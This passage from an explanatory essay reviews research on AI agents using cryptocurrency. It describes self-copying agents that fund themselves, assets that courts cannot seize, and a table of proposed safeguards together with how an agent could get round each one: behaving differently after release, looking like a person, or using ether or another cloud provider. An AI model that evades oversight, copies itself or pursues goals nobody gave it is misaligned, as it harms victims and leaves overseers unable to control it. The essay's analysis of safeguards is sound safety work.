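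Whether anyone profits from the copies depends partly on how the developer arranges their wallets. The copies might all share a wallet with the developer, or each might keep its own and send the developer part of its surplus. Both arrangements leave a trail to a person, but there may be no trail if each copy keeps everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier because developers want the income.

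Seizing an agent's assets would be difficult for the same reasons as stopping its payments. A court could ask an issuer to freeze stablecoins, but it could not take ether from an address whose key nobody can use. Seizure would be possible only if the developer kept the money in a smart contract that lets a court or trustee withdraw it, and a developer who wanted to escape the law would have no reason to do this.

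### Proposed safeguards

Marino and Juels call for research on four kinds of safeguard. The table considers how each might work against the pyramid scheme.

| Safeguard | How it could help | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents for harmful use of cryptocurrency before release | The developer discovers that the agent tends to create fraudulent contracts | The developer skips the test, or the agent behaves differently after release |
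| Build limits into wallets and contracts, such as human co-signers, reversible payments and kill switches | A co-signer refuses to deploy the contract, or someone turns it off later | The agent uses an ordinary wallet and a contract without a kill switch |
| Monitor blockchains for agents' activity | An exchange notices the scheme and refuses its money | The agent's transactions look like a person's |
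| Require proof of human approval for unusual payments | A stablecoin issuer holds the payouts until a person confirms them | The scheme uses ether, or a deceived person approves the payouts |

Marino and Juels say the tests should include agents without wallets, because an agent may learn to use cryptocurrency on its own. OpenAI's experience on the test network supports this. Marino and Juels also want researchers to measure whether having money makes an agent better at other dangerous tasks, especially copying itself.

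They recommend applying the new limits only to agents, since people who use blockchains would probably resist broad controls on their own payments. The software would then need a way to identify which addresses belong to agents. A wallet provider can label the agents it serves, but an agent that creates its own address can avoid the label. The limits would therefore work best on agents whose developers already want them to be safe.

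Qu and colleagues focus on the computing that an agent needs to keep running. They suggest that cloud companies look for unusual patterns in automated server rentals and that sensitive services require evidence that a customer is human. These measures could detect an agent that is spreading to new machines even if its payments attract no attention. They would also inconvenience legitimate businesses that rent servers automatically, and an agent could look for a provider that has not adopted them.

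### Three objections

Marino and Juels discuss three objections to their argument. The first is that they overstate how well blockchains resist control. Issuers can freeze stablecoins, exchanges can identify customers, and investigators can trace payments on a public ledger. Some contracts include a way to stop or change them, and Ethereum's users once agreed to reverse the effects of past transactions. Marino and Juels accept that these gaps in resistance make the harms milder, and several of their safeguards rely on the same gaps. The concession is substantial because it means the danger depends on which token, contract and services an agent uses.

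The second objection is that fears about AI error and misuse are exaggerated, or that better training will solve the problem. Training does seem to help, since most attacks on current models in the payment tests failed. But an agent that usually behaves well can still do lasting damage by creating one bad contract that nobody can remove, and better training doesn't protect against a person who wants the agent to commit fraud.

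Marino and Juels answer a possible objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a program in place of a human criminal. They argue that agents can act on a much larger scale, make unexpected errors and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. The same would be true of an agent with a bank account, so this does not show that cryptocurrency is the cause. Their case is stronger when AI agents and cryptocurrency are considered together. People already run pyramid schemes through contracts that nobody can delete, but a human fraudster intends the scheme and can go to prison for it. An agent could create the same contract while following a careless instruction, and its operator might learn of the scheme only after the victims had paid.
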